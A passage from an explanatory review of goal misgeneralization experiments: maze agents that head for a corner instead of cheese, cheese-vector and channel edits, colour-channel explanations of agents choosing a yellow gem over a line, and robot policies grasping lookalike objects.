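Here n is the number of steps, and each p is the probability that the policy takes the correct step. The root stops long paths from scoring low merely because they are long. In 13 by 13 mazes without cheese, the average score over all target squares was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone, and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, with a smaller value of 1.0 in each. These scores reflect geometric averages per step, not success rates. On a path of ten steps, a score of 0.647 means that the mouse has about a 1.3 percent chance of walking straight to the target without a wrong or wasted move, and 0.695 means about 2.6 percent.

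Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also steer towards cheese in ways that the 11 channels don't capture. An edit to channel 88 had much the same effect as one to channel 55, but Mini and colleagues found that channel 42 influenced the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top right. If some of the network's responses to cheese affect the mouse only in the top right, cheese elsewhere would have less influence even though the network detects it.

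### Subtracting the cheese

The group's best-known experiment removes the cheese's effect from the whole layer at once. Mini and colleagues put the mouse at its starting square and ran the network on the maze twice, once with the cheese and once without it, recording all 32,768 activations at the network's midpoint each time. The cheese vector is the activations with the cheese minus the activations without it. They then let the mouse move through the maze with the cheese in place and subtracted this vector from the activations at every step.

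At the starting square, subtracting the vector exactly reproduces the activations of a maze without cheese, because the vector is the difference between the activations with and without cheese at that square. Once the mouse moves, an exact match is no longer guaranteed, because the vector stays the same. For example, an activation at the cheese's position might be 0.6 with the cheese and −0.2 without it, which makes the vector's entry there 0.8. If the mouse is still far from the cheese after a few steps, this activation will probably still be near 0.6, and subtracting 0.8 brings it to about −0.2.

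Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and the mouse mostly headed for the top right instead. General damage to the network does not explain this change. When Mini and colleagues added random numbers of similar size, the mouse's movements became incoherent.

Adding the vector instead of subtracting it had almost no effect. This surprised the group, who had first thought of the vector as an amount of motivation to seek cheese, so adding it should have sent the mouse to the cheese more often.

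Grietzer proposed that the vector affects whether the network detects cheese at one particular position. Subtracting the vector would make the network register no cheese there. Adding it would strengthen the signal for cheese the network has already detected, which need not change anything. If this hypothesis is right, a vector from one maze should also work in another maze with cheese at the same position in the image, even if the walls differ.

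That prediction held. The cheese vector from the maze with seed 0 (the number the game uses to generate the maze) also made the mouse ignore the cheese in seed 795, which has different walls but cheese in the same place. It had no effect in seed 3, where the cheese is elsewhere. In general, Mini and colleagues found that a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first.

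The most direct test compares a mouse whose network has had the vector subtracted with an unedited mouse in a maze that has no cheese. If subtraction only stops the network from seeing the cheese, the two should behave identically. They did so over the whole maze in seeds 0 and 12, but not in seed 7. Mini and colleagues report a mismatch in "a few mazes" and conclude that hiding the cheese is an important but incomplete approximation to what the vector does. They present these comparisons as examples and give no rate of agreement.

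Maze size might explain the exceptions. Seed 7 is only 5 by 5 squares, while seed 12 is 23 by 23. In a small maze the mouse is always near the cheese, so activations around the cheese also depend on where the mouse is, and a vector computed from the starting square soon becomes inaccurate as the mouse moves. The mismatch would then come from a flaw in the editing method and wouldn't be evidence against the blindness hypothesis. Three mazes are far too few to tell, but testing more could show whether the mismatch grows as mazes shrink.

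A reader of the original post suggested a way to generalise the hypothesis. Doing the subtraction on the pixels of the input image would erase the cheese, and the mouse would behave as if there were none. The same should hold in later layers for as long as the network is still mostly decoding the image. The layer at which subtraction stops working would then mark roughly where the network starts to plan its moves, which would make the distinction between seeing and choosing measurable. The boundary might not be sharp, since a network can decode one part of the image while it already uses another to choose a direction.

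Turner's companion experiment produced the opposite asymmetry. He opened a passage to the extreme top right of a maze and calculated how this changed the network's activations. Adding that difference drew the mouse more strongly to the corner, but subtracting it had no effect. Turner could not explain why. When he added this top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector, he got both effects.

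The top-right vector may be as perceptual as the cheese vector, although Mini and colleagues suggest that it raises the priority of the corner. The two mazes used to compute it differ in an open passage, so adding the vector may make the network behave as if that passage were there. Turner found that a top-right vector from a small maze can attract the mouse to the middle of a larger one. That makes sense if the vector marks a place in the image, because padding surrounds small mazes and puts their corners closer to the middle of the image. A general increase in the priority of the corner would have sent the mouse to the larger maze's corner.

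### Looking for the failure near the output

The cheese-tracking channels sit in the middle of the network. A follow-up project from July 2023 looked for the source of the misgeneralization in the last convolutional layer, just before the layers that choose the action. It compared two mazes that differed in the position of a single wall, so that the path to the cheese led up in one and right in the other. Channels whose activations differed sharply between the two mazes were candidates for carrying the direction to the cheese.

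Several channels have a simple interpretation. For example, the mouse goes up when the total activation of channel 121 is high, and right when that of channel 73 is high. High values occurred only around the mouse's position, so by this stage the information seems to have moved from the cheese to where the mouse has to act on it.

The next test used mazes in which the mouse stood at a decision square and channel 73 was strongly active. When the cheese was in the training region, the cheese lay to the right and the mouse went right in 98 percent of mazes. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went right in 98 percent, but the cheese lay to the right in only 33 percent. In the other 65 percent, going right led to the corner but not to the cheese. The comparison is somewhat unfair because decision squares in the first group are on average closer to both the cheese and the corner. Even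 so, the later layers respond to the channel in the same way in both groups, but in the second group the channel often points to the corner instead of the cheese.

To check that such channels affect the mouse, the author put the cheese in the bottom right corner of 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares, where a signal to go up is usually unhelpful. The mouse found the cheese in 40 percent of the mazes when unedited and in 52 percent with channel 121 set to zero. The failure is therefore partly in this channel or the layers that feed it, though the mouse still missed the cheese in nearly half of the mazes after the edit.

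This narrows the search but doesn't establish what kind of failure it is. If channel 73 indicates the way to the cheese, it is often wrong outside the training region, and the agent has made a mistake about its route. But it may instead indicate the way to whatever the network is currently heading for, in which case it may be entirely correct and the network has chosen the corner as its destination. The two descriptions almost always coincided in training, and a high value in channel 73 doesn't show whether the cheese or the corner produced it.

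The author guessed that the network first learned to go to the corner and later learned to go to the cheese, and that training stopped once it was accurate enough, before the older tendency had disappeared. Nobody has tested this by following the network through training, but newer work makes it more plausible. Brown and Young trained maze agents for 3 million steps to reach one object, then for another 3 million to reach a different one. Afterward, the agents still tended to pursue features of the first object, even features that the second object lacked. The parallel is loose, though, because Brown and Young changed which object earned the reward, while the mouse was rewarded for reaching cheese throughout.

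### Registered at the midpoint, passed over at the fork

If the network registered the cheese too weakly, strengthening the signal should help. Adding the cheese vector roughly doubles the cheese's contribution to the whole layer, but it did not make the mouse more likely to turn towards the cheese. Mini and colleagues also tried other multiples of the vector and saw no appreciable difference. Similarly, when channel 55 was edited to nine times the usual value, the mouse still ignored many targets far from its route to the corner. A weak signal at the network's midpoint is therefore a poor explanation for most of these failures. The problem seems to be how the later layers use the signal, which is closer to undervaluing in the strict sense.

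Most of this evidence is limited because it pools mazes in which the mouse reached the cheese with mazes in which it did not. The unedited network already gave a median probability of 0.81 to heading for the cheese at the decision square, so adding the vector had little room to improve on this in many mazes. The mazes in which the mouse turned away matter most. For these, it would help to know how strong the cheese signal was and whether removing the cheese from the image changes the action probabilities. If they stay the same, the cheese had no influence there. If the probability of turning towards its location drops from, say, 0.3 to 0.05, the cheese had some influence, but too little to make the mouse turn towards it.

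*Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) examines a few individual cases in one of the same pretrained maze networks, using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output. With the cheese at the bottom left, the map highlighted the top right strongly and the cheese only slightly, and the network gave a 69 percent probability to moving right. With the mouse equally far from the cheese and the top right boundary, the map highlighted the cheese strongly, yet the mouse moved away from it towards the top right. So the cheese's pixels can affect the output even when the mouse doesn't go towards the cheese. But the maps don't show whether those pixels made the mouse more or less likely to move towards it.

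Trim and Grayston also considered whether the mouse might go to the corner as a step toward reaching the cheese. They put it in the top right corner with a straight path to the cheese on its left. It assigned less than 10 percent probability to moving left and about 51 percent to moving down. This result counts against the idea, at least in the one maze they tried.

Searching a network for a target one channel at a time can miss it, because the network can represent the target in the combined activity of many channels. In one of the early layers, the researchers found no single channel that responded specifically to the cheese, and they wondered whether the network was ignoring it. But when they grouped positions in the first layer by their activations across all 64 channels, the cheese formed its own group.

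"Undervaluing" may also be the wrong word because the network's treatment of the cheese need not be faulty. When Turner added a top-right vector from seed 0 to the network's activations in seed 2, the mouse headed for the corner and ignored the cheese, although he had not removed the cheese or deliberately weakened its signal. The mouse can pass by cheese that the network has registered because the pull towards the corner is stronger. The cheese's weight is too small only relative to that pull, and in training the cheese and the corner almost never pulled the mouse in different directions for long.

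## When an agent chases an object of the goal's colour, has it misidentified the goal or adopted another one?

Langosco and colleagues also ran a maze experiment in which two objects competed, rather than an object and a place as in the cheese mazes. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared at a random spot in each maze, so no corner or direction was associated with the reward. For the test, they replaced the yellow line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, also at random spots. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner but otherwise usually went to the gem. It did so in 89 percent of 102 trials, not counting mazes in which it had to cross the red line to get to the gem.

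The agent may have learned to pursue yellow objects, a goal its designers did not intend. Or it may have the intended goal but mistake the yellow gem for the yellow line, in which case the two objects would produce much the same activations in its network. Both explanations predict that it will go to the gem.

Langosco and colleagues did not have to decide whether the agent had misidentified the goal or adopted another one, because their verbal definition of goal misgeneralization depends on behaviour. They add that the case counts only if the designer meant the agent to collect lines and not gems. The training levels don't show what the designer intended, since every rewarded object was both yellow and a line.

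### How much of the line could the agent see?

The agent can only choose between objects that appear in the shrunken image it receives, and one of them is often missing. Ramanauskas and Şimşek began by trying to reproduce the experiment with the original code. They found that the line was missing from the image in about half of 100 randomly chosen levels, and the gem in about a fifth. In a 25 by 25 maze, each square shrinks to a patch two or three pixels on a side. The objects that did appear were one to four coloured pixels in size. The gem was also drawn in a slightly different yellow from the yellow line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

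For this reason Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the original result relatively weak. A rough calculation suggests that the disappearing line inflates the count but cannot produce 89 percent by itself, so the result still needs explaining. Suppose the two objects vanish independently. Both are then visible in 40 percent of levels, only the gem in another 40, only the line in 10, and neither in 10. Suppose too that an agent goes to the visible object when it can see only one, and finds each object first half the time when it can see neither. An agent that always chose a visible line over a visible gem would end up at the gem in 45 percent of levels, one with no preference in 65 percent, and one that always chose a visible gem in 85 percent. If the objects tend to vanish in the same levels, these figures move by five points at most.

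The shrinking may have mattered more during training. An agent that often could not see the yellow line had to find it some other way. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned a search routine, such as following the left wall, as well as learning to go to a line it could see. A line reduced to three pixels also has hardly any shape to learn. In many levels of the original experiment, the agent could probably have distinguished a yellow line from a yellow gem only by colour, and their colours were nearly the same.

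### A hundred agents in a simpler maze

To remove these complications, Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colours, with each colour channel at either 0 or 255. They fixed the maze at 5 by 5 squares with no padding around it, so the shapes stayed visible in the agent's image. They also removed dead ends, which can force an agent to cross one object to reach the other. A training run now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train 100 agents on the yellow line. These agents differed only in their random seed, which fixes the network's initial weights and the training levels. Each agent then played the same 1,000 new levels.

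The researchers measured preference by how often an agent reached one object before the other, and capability by how many steps it took to reach an object. An agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. To estimate how often, they put an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object, and it stepped on the invisible object about 20 percent of the time. They therefore treated reaching an object first in 80 percent of levels as a full preference for it.

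Given a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents stayed capable and strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment. Several stayed just as capable but had no preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then changed only the colour of the line in the test. With a green line, most agents again stayed capable, but many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. With a blue line, some agents became less capable.

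Neither reading easily explains these results. An agent that wants yellow things should go to the gem whatever colour the line is. If the agent goes to the gem because it mistakes gems for lines, it is not obvious why it would make that mistake less often when the line is green than when it is red.

### Yellow, one channel at a time

Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the pattern to the colour channel each agent learned to use to detect the line. The table gives each object's value in the three channels.

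| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Blue line | 0 | 0 | 255 |
| Black background | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In training, an agent could find the yellow line equally well using the red channel or the green one, so which one it learns to rely on is arbitrary. If it relies on green, it cannot detect a red line on black, so it goes to the yellow gem, the only object it can detect. To an observer, this looks like a choice of yellow over red.

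When a green line replaces the red one, the line and the gem both have a value of 255 in the green channel, and the line is missing from the red channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents that went to the green line relied on green, and that those that relied on red went to the gem. This fits, but only with an assumption they don't spell out, that the agents relying on green had also learned something about shape. Brightness cannot explain why they would choose the line over an equally bright gem. The channel would then determine which objects an agent can detect, and shape would influence which of those it approaches.

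The textured backgrounds in this first round of tests make the results harder to interpret, because they are not equally bright in all three colour channels and can hide an object in one of them. Yellow contains no blue, so against a light texture a yellow line appears dark in the blue channel, and an agent could also find it there. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the textures are why the red line and the green line gave such different results. When they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the two results looked much more alike.

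The black backgrounds also let Ramanauskas and Şimşek test the channel explanation more directly. They gave each agent a choice between a red line and a green line, which have the same shape and share no channel. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. If the channel explanation is right, the agents that favour the green line should be the ones that favour the yellow gem over a red line. In a regression across the agents, one preference accounted for 56 percent of the variation in the other (R² = 0.56).

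That is good evidence that the channel matters, although Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a tighter relationship. With 1,000 levels per agent, chance can explain little of the remaining 44 percent. Part of it could come from fitting a straight line to preferences that level off at around 80 percent. The rest is presumably due to something other than the choice of channel.

### Agents that the channels do not explain

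One agent in the regression, called Agent-8894 after its seed, preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem. An agent that relied only on green could not show this pattern, because it would not see the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek guess that the agent learned both features and prefers green, but has a stronger preference for the line shape.

A larger problem comes from 100 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a red line on a black background. Red appears in only one channel, so these agents had no arbitrary choice between channels to make. They were then offered a yellow line and a red gem. Both objects have a value of 255 in the red channel, and the yellow line also has the right shape, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected the agents to go to the line. But about half the agents pursued the line and half the gem, which the researchers say they cannot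 explain.

In another of their tests, the same agents had to choose between a red line and a green or blue one. They reached the red line first in more than 80 percent of levels, more than accidental contact should allow. The agents seem to have steered around the other line, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest they may have taken it for a wall. If green can repel an agent in this way, the green component of a yellow line might repel it too, and some agents would then go to the red gem. This is a guess, though it would be a fairly simple extension of the channel explanation.

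They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White has a value of 255 in all three colour channels, which gives an agent more ways to find the line. Two of these agents showed no preference between the white line and a yellow one. White and yellow differ only in blue, so these two agents apparently ignored the blue channel and could not tell the lines apart. This is about as clear a perceptual limitation as any in the experiments, and it never hurt the agents' performance in training.

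Another test of the white-line agents gives more direct evidence on whether such agents pursue a colour. They could choose between a white gem, which has exactly the colour of the trained target, and a yellow line, which has the target's shape and two of its three colour channels. Only one of the 512 agents strongly preferred the gem while remaining highly capable. If the agents had mainly learned to pursue white things, many more should have done so. The exception, Agent-439, may have relied on the blue channel, in which a yellow line on black is invisible. Brown and Young likewise found that shape influenced their agents' choices more than colour did, in a different maze where red, green and blue objects each used a single colour channel.

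The claim that an agent relying on green "wants yellow things" is testable and wrong, because the agent will also pursue a green line. It is not quite right to say that it mistakes the gem for the line either. If it prefers a green line to an equally bright gem, it can tell the two shapes apart. It seems to have missed the red line rather than misidentified the gem.

That still leaves the question of why it goes to a gem at all. Every training maze contained one object, and going to that object always paid. No agent ever lost reward by approaching the wrong thing, so none had to learn what the wrong thing looks like. The simplest rule that works in training is to go to whatever stands out from the walls and floor in the channel the agent uses. An agent with that rule has no need to represent lines or yellowness. (Even this does not cover everything, since some agents did better than chance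 when neither object was visible.)

### Red objects and robot arms

*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) reported a similar dependence on single colours in an earlier experiment with simulated robot arms. Agents controlling two kinds of arm, Fetch and Jaco, learned to reach a red sphere. They received a 64 by 64 pixel camera image, and some also received the positions and speeds of the arm's joints. They got a reward only when the arm came within 10 centimetres of the sphere, and training included no competing objects.

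Dai and colleagues then added one distractor at a time. A yellow sphere and a blue sphere matched the target in size and shape, and a red cube matched it in width and colour. The table gives the percentage of targets that each kind of agent reached within 20 steps.

| Agent | No distractor | Yellow sphere | Blue sphere | Red cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaco, camera only | 99.5 | 28.1 | 72.0 | 27.4 |
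| Jaco, camera and joints | 99.5 | 45.1 | 91.4 | 25.8 |
| Fetch, camera only | 100.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 77.5 |
| Fetch, camera and joints | 100.0 | 87.5 | 99.5 | 24.3 |

The Jaco agents did worst with the red cube and the yellow sphere. These objects differ in shape and, to a human eye, in colour, but both are bright in the red channel. The blue sphere, which has the target's shape but no red, reduced their performance much less. Dai and colleagues conclude that the Jaco agents mainly detect large red components and treat them as the target.

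The yellow sphere, however, hardly affected the Fetch agents, so they must have used something besides brightness in the red channel, perhaps the absence of green. The red cube still impaired their performance, especially that of the agent that also received joint readings. Dai and colleagues think that this agent relied mostly on colour, whereas the camera-only agent had to locate its own arm by sight and so developed better vision, which helped it distinguish shapes. A distractor that is harmless to one agent can therefore severely impair another with the same task and a similar network.

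The description "treats red parts as the target" goes a little beyond what Dai and colleagues measured. Their success rate records only whether the arm reached the sphere in time, so it doesn't show where the arm went when it failed. The arm may have gone to the cube, or it may have stopped between two red objects because it was responding to both. Going to the cube would resemble the maze agent going to the gem, while stopping between the objects would be closer to a capability failure.

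Saliency maps are poor evidence about whether an agent has confused the red cube with its target. Both kinds of Jaco agent lost more than 70 percentage points when the cube was present, but the maps showed that it had a large influence on the output of one kind and very little on the other.

These agents trained with fixed colours and textures. Dai and colleagues also trained agents while constantly changing the appearance of everything except the red sphere, a method called domain randomisation. The arm and the table could then also be red, so being red no longer identified the target. Jaco agents that trained this way and received joint readings still reached 97.0 percent of targets with the red cube present. But in a further test with the cube in nine different positions, the best of these agents averaged only 46 percent, so randomisation evidently did not teach it to tell a sphere from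 a cube reliably.

### Keys that the agent cannot pick up

Langosco and colleagues describe another lookalike, a picture of something the agent has already collected. In their Keys and Chests game, the agent walks through a maze picking up keys. When it reaches a chest while holding a key, it opens the chest, uses up the key and gets a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

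In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Langosco and colleagues describe its behavioural objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They think the agent may have learned this partly because keys offer more frequent guidance than chests, and collecting them was associated with reward in training. This part of its behaviour is a fairly ordinary case of pursuing the wrong goal.

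The game also shows the agent's current keys in the top right corner of the screen. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to collect the keys in this display, even though there were still chests it could have opened. The agent's preference for keys does not fully explain this, because it already had those keys. It apparently failed to distinguish a picture of its inventory from objects in the maze.

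The agent makes a perceptual error when it misreads the display, and it has a wrong goal because it pursues keys after they have stopped being useful. It also keeps trying to reach a place it cannot get to, which is hardly competent behaviour. In the yellow-gem experiment, a wrong goal and a misidentified target were rival explanations of one choice, but here the behaviour requires both. An agent that wanted only to open chests could ignore the icons once it held enough keys, even if it mistook them for real ones, and an agent that wanted keys but understood the display would not chase the icons.

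The shift in the number of keys probably made the error more visible. In training, keys were scarce and chests plentiful, so the agent could usually spend a key soon after finding it. In the test, keys accumulated, and once the agent had picked up all the real ones, the only keys left on the screen were the icons. Langosco and colleagues do not report how often this happened and did not examine the network, so it isn't known whether its activations differed between the icons and real keys.

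### Robots and lookalikes in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now run similar tests on robot policies that handle tomatoes, cups and cubes. These policies mostly learned by imitating demonstrations, not from reward. Many are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. These tests are useful to compare with the maze experiment, but they do not replicate it.

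In the closest study, *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small imitation policy to put an object into a container in simulation. They then added objects and containers that matched the right ones in colour, in shape or in neither. In the harder of two tasks, the policy succeeded in 99.7 percent of attempts without these additions. With three other objects of the target's colour present, it picked up the target in only 39.2 percent. Once it had picked up the right object, it went on to lift it 93.8 percent of the time and then to place it correctly 95.5 percent of the time. Most failures were therefore wrong choices rather than clumsy movements.

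Adding two extra containers of the right shape left picking at 97.5 percent but reduced correct placement to 33.9 percent. The same policy was most sensitive to colour when it chose an object and to shape when it chose a container, so a general preference for one kind of feature is an unlikely explanation. Chavan and colleagues warn that the pattern may be specific to the objects they used, and that confirming it would require varying colour and shape fully independently.

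They also examined the network's activations. During placement, the distractors substantially changed the activations near the policy's output, and the usual difference between "picking" and "placing" activations mostly disappeared. This might mean the distractors confused the network's perception of the scene. But activations this close to the output also depend on what the policy is about to do, so they might change in a similar way if the network saw everything correctly and chose the wrong container. Chavan and colleagues treat these measurements as correlational.

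A separate experiment with cups shows more about what such a network can distinguish. It used a modified policy that also receives a cropped picture of its target. When given a picture of a distractor instead, the policy chose the distractor 35 to 91 percent of the time, up from at most 1 percent. The modified policy can evidently tell the cups apart by appearance, but the standard policy never receives such a picture, so the result does not show whether it could do the same.

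Larger models make similar errors. In *Veo-Act*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Physical Intelligence's vision-language-action model π0.5 on pairs such as a tomato and a red cube or a green pepper and a green cube. With only the target present, a simulated robot hand reached it in 29 of 30 trials. With the lookalike nearby, the hand reached the target first in 14 of 30. Zhang and colleagues then kept the lookalike in place but had a video-generation model plan the approach before π0.5 took over for the grasp. The hand now reached the target first in 28 of 30 trials and completed the whole task in all 28. So π0.5 could handle the object once another system had guided the hand to it. But the planner could have helped either by correctly identifying the target or by overriding a tendency to pursue the lookalike.

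*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced the target, a red apple, with a red block. The policies often tried to grasp the block, but π0.5 rejected it in 85 percent of trials, so it must be able to distinguish a red block from a red apple, at least on an uncluttered table. Together with its errors with the tomato and the cube, this suggests that a model may tell two objects apart and still go to the wrong one. The inference is shaky because the two groups adapted π0.5 to different robots and tasks, and one version may distinguish objects that the other cannot.

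The policies that did grasp the block may not have responded to its colour. The block was in the apple's usual place, and the paper attributes such grasps partly to memorised locations. In its tests on a real arm, moving a target to an unfamiliar spot could make the policy ignore it and reach for remembered coordinates.

The paper also attributes some failures in cluttered scenes to low-resolution images. Restricting a related vision-language model to a single image of 224 by 224 pixels reduced its score on a test of locating things in pictures from 29.5 to 7.5. This resembles the problem of the disappearing lines, and if low resolution did cause the failures, that would favour misidentification as the explanation. However, the test used questions about still images and does not show that low resolution caused any particular grasp.

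A simpler possibility, which also came up with the maze agents, is that the agent pursues whatever object is present. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) reports a check in which the robot sees a single object and is told to pick up either that object or a different one. Across 20 attempts per combination, the policies grasped the object in front of them almost regardless of the instruction. Such a policy may pick up a red cube when asked for a tomato simply because the cube is there, without preferring red or mistaking the cube for a tomato. A test with a colour-matched distractor therefore also needs one that shares neither colour nor shape with the target. Chavan and colleagues included such distractors and found that colour-matched objects disrupted picking most.

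Some benchmarks now count wrong choices separately from failed movements. *TAG* (2026) finds that many errors in cluttered scenes are plausible grasps that land slightly off target or on the wrong object. Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, give a formula for the distinction:

L = S / (S + D)

Here S is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task it was given, and D is the share in which it completes some other feasible task instead. If it completes the right task in 40 percent of attempts, a wrong one in 40 percent and none in 20 percent, then L is 0.5. Attempts in which it completes no task do not lower L. The formula separates competence from choice well, but it gives the same value whether the robot mistook the cube for the tomato or recognised both and took the cube.

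To separate those cases, researchers need evidence of what the network represents when it chooses wrongly. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, looked for such evidence in a related failure. They kept the scene fixed but changed the instruction to name another object that was visible and within reach. Across four policies in simulation, the robot still went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 percent of trials, and for the newly requested one in 0.5 to 13.0 percent. Yet in the two policies they probed, linear probes could identify the requested object from the network's activations almost perfectly.

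This looks like undervaluing, but the probes used activations at the instruction's word positions, so they may have recovered only the object's name, which was already in the input. In one example, Jiang and colleagues changed the request from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, and the attention from the new name stayed on the tomato sauce. A network can encode the right name and still connect it to the wrong thing in the image, which would be a perceptual failure. For the tomato and the red cube, a comparable test would have to probe the activations from the image in trials where the hand goes to the cube, and check whether they still distinguish the two objects.

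## What is an agent doing when it moves skilfully but arrives nowhere?

A partly competent agent that wanders reaches no place an observer can name, unlike a maze agent that goes to a gem instead of a line. Researchers have mostly noticed wandering while studying something else, so few cases are documented, and those in little detail.

Mini and colleagues describe two examples in their captions. In one maze, the mouse follows the route to the top right but stops short of the corner. In another, it settles towards the bottom right, and it goes all the way to the top right only when they add the top-right vector to the network's activations. They don't report how common such endings are. Their regressions measure only whether the mouse reached the cheese, so the 28.6 percent of mazes in which it failed include both those where it went to the corner and those where it stopped somewhere else.

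A mouse that stops a few squares short of the corner may have gone where it learned to go, because the cheese could lie anywhere in the training region. Episodes also ended at the cheese, so the network never had to learn what to do in that region when there was no cheese. This explanation fits less well for the mouse that settled towards the bottom right. It reached the corner after the edit, so it could evidently follow the route, but something about the unedited network left it elsewhere.

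The other cases come from Ramanauskas and Şimşek. They took agents trained to reach a yellow line on a black background and put them in mazes where both objects were black, and so invisible. Some agents still reached an object in 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for a random agent and 4 for a trained agent with a visible goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ask what algorithm these agents could be using but leave the question open. Among the 512 agents trained on a white line, Agent-2875 did worse than a random agent when both lines were a single pure colour (red, green or blue). Agent-9510 performed much worse when the maze contained two white lines, although it had learned to reach a white line.

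### What an average can hide

An episode in these mazes ends after 500 steps if the agent hasn't reached anything, so a few episodes that run to the limit can dominate the mean episode length. If an agent takes 4 steps in every level it solves and is stuck until the end in the others, each failure adds as many steps to the total as 125 solved levels.

| Levels in which the agent is stuck | Mean steps | Median steps |
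|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 4 |
| 7% | 39 | 4 |
| 19% | 98 | 4 |
| 40% | 202 | 4 |

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's hypothetical agent, with a mean of 200 and a median of 4, is close to the last row, but the third row may matter more here. An agent can solve four out of five levels perfectly and still score slightly worse than random, so Agent-2875's result does not show that it moved badly in general.

The agents that averaged 38 steps can't have gone straight to objects they couldn't see. But an agent that found an object in 14 steps in 95 percent of levels, and got stuck in the rest, would also average 38. That agent would usually search efficiently, which is different from being half competent everywhere. Ramanauskas and Şimşek rarely saw this split, so it probably isn't the usual explanation for a middling mean. For the agents that did show it, the median and the share of episodes that reached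 the step limit would be useful.

The random agent may also be too weak a baseline. Procgen games offer 15 actions, but only four of them do anything in Maze, and trained agents quickly learn to use just those four. Ramanauskas and Şimşek don't specify whether their random agent draws from all 15. If it does, only about 26 of its 96 actions are attempts to move, and an agent that picked at random among the four working moves would need roughly 26 steps. The agents that averaged 38 steps would then be doing worse than chance, and may have learned nothing about searching beyond which actions work. Testing a random agent restricted to the four moves would show whether this baseline is in fact lower than 38 steps.

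### A search habit

If those agents do beat a fair random baseline, they may have learned a way to cover the maze that works without a visible goal, like the wall-following that Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected in the original yellow-line experiment.

A network can learn to search. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) trained agents in Procgen Maze without rewarding them for reaching the cheese. At each step, the agent's reward was the logarithm of the distance between the current image and its second-closest match among the earlier images of that episode, so revisiting a position brought little reward. Reaching the cheese ended the episode and cut off further reward, so the agent learned to avoid it. In the maze they illustrate, the mouse visits every reachable square and steers around the cheese.

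Zisselman and colleagues judged how well their agents explored by comparing them with a hand-written wall-follower. It turns right if there is neither a wall nor the goal on its right, and otherwise goes straight, or left if something blocks the way. The trained agents achieved more than 90 percent of the wall-follower's exploration score and covered the whole maze in 70 percent of levels. With 200 training levels, their exploration score was only 1.7 percent lower on unseen levels than on training levels, while the score of agents trained to reach the cheese was 38.8 percent lower. An agent's search habit could therefore plausibly survive in a new setting where its pursuit of a goal fails.

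Unlike the agents of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, however, these agents had a memory, which Zisselman and colleagues found vital in Maze. Unless the picture shows which way the mouse last moved, a mouse halfway along a dead end receives the same image on the way in as on the way out. A policy without memory then gives the same action probabilities both times, so the mouse can't reliably walk in and then out again, which it must do to follow a wall through a maze with dead ends.

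The simplified mazes have no dead ends, and any such maze contains a loop. A policy without memory can go round a loop by assigning one direction to each square, so the agents that averaged 38 steps could have learned a fixed circuit. But they had little reason to, because in training they could always see the yellow line against the black background. In the original mazes, the line often vanished, which made searching worthwhile, but dead ends made it hard to search without memory. The agents in the simplified mazes might still have learned a circuit early in training, before they could recognise the line, and kept it. Nobody has checked, though plotting a few of their paths through the empty mazes would probably be enough.

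### A faint goal, or two at once

A mouse may also wander because something attracts it only weakly. Suppose a mouse in a corridor steps towards the cheese with probability 0.55 and away from it with probability 0.45. It gains a tenth of a square per step on average, so it takes about 100 steps to reach cheese ten squares away. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, it takes about 11. If time runs out first, a weakly attracted mouse can look as if it has no goal. In the network that Mini and colleagues studied, the pull of the cheese weakens with distance, and strengthening the pull of the corner brought the mouse from the bottom right to the top right. This is the best evidence that weak attraction explains any of the documented cases, but it comes from a single maze.

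Agent-9510 may have had the reverse problem of two strong goals. If a mouse between two white lines steps left, the right-hand line may become more attractive, so the mouse steps back. Without memory, it can repeat this indefinitely. Zisselman and colleagues anticipated a similar loop in a system that switches between two policies, where one moves the mouse to a square and the other moves it back. They avoided it by letting the exploring policy keep control for a random number of steps.

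A mouse with a faint goal will usually arrive if it has enough time, while a trapped mouse gains much less from extra time. Where the mouse with a faint goal lingers, its action probabilities should be nearly equal. The trapped mouse's policy may instead strongly favour one direction on one square and the opposite direction on another. Mini and colleagues already draw arrows showing the policy's net direction at every square of a maze, so they could tell these cases apart from the arrows.

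### Noise as cause and as remedy

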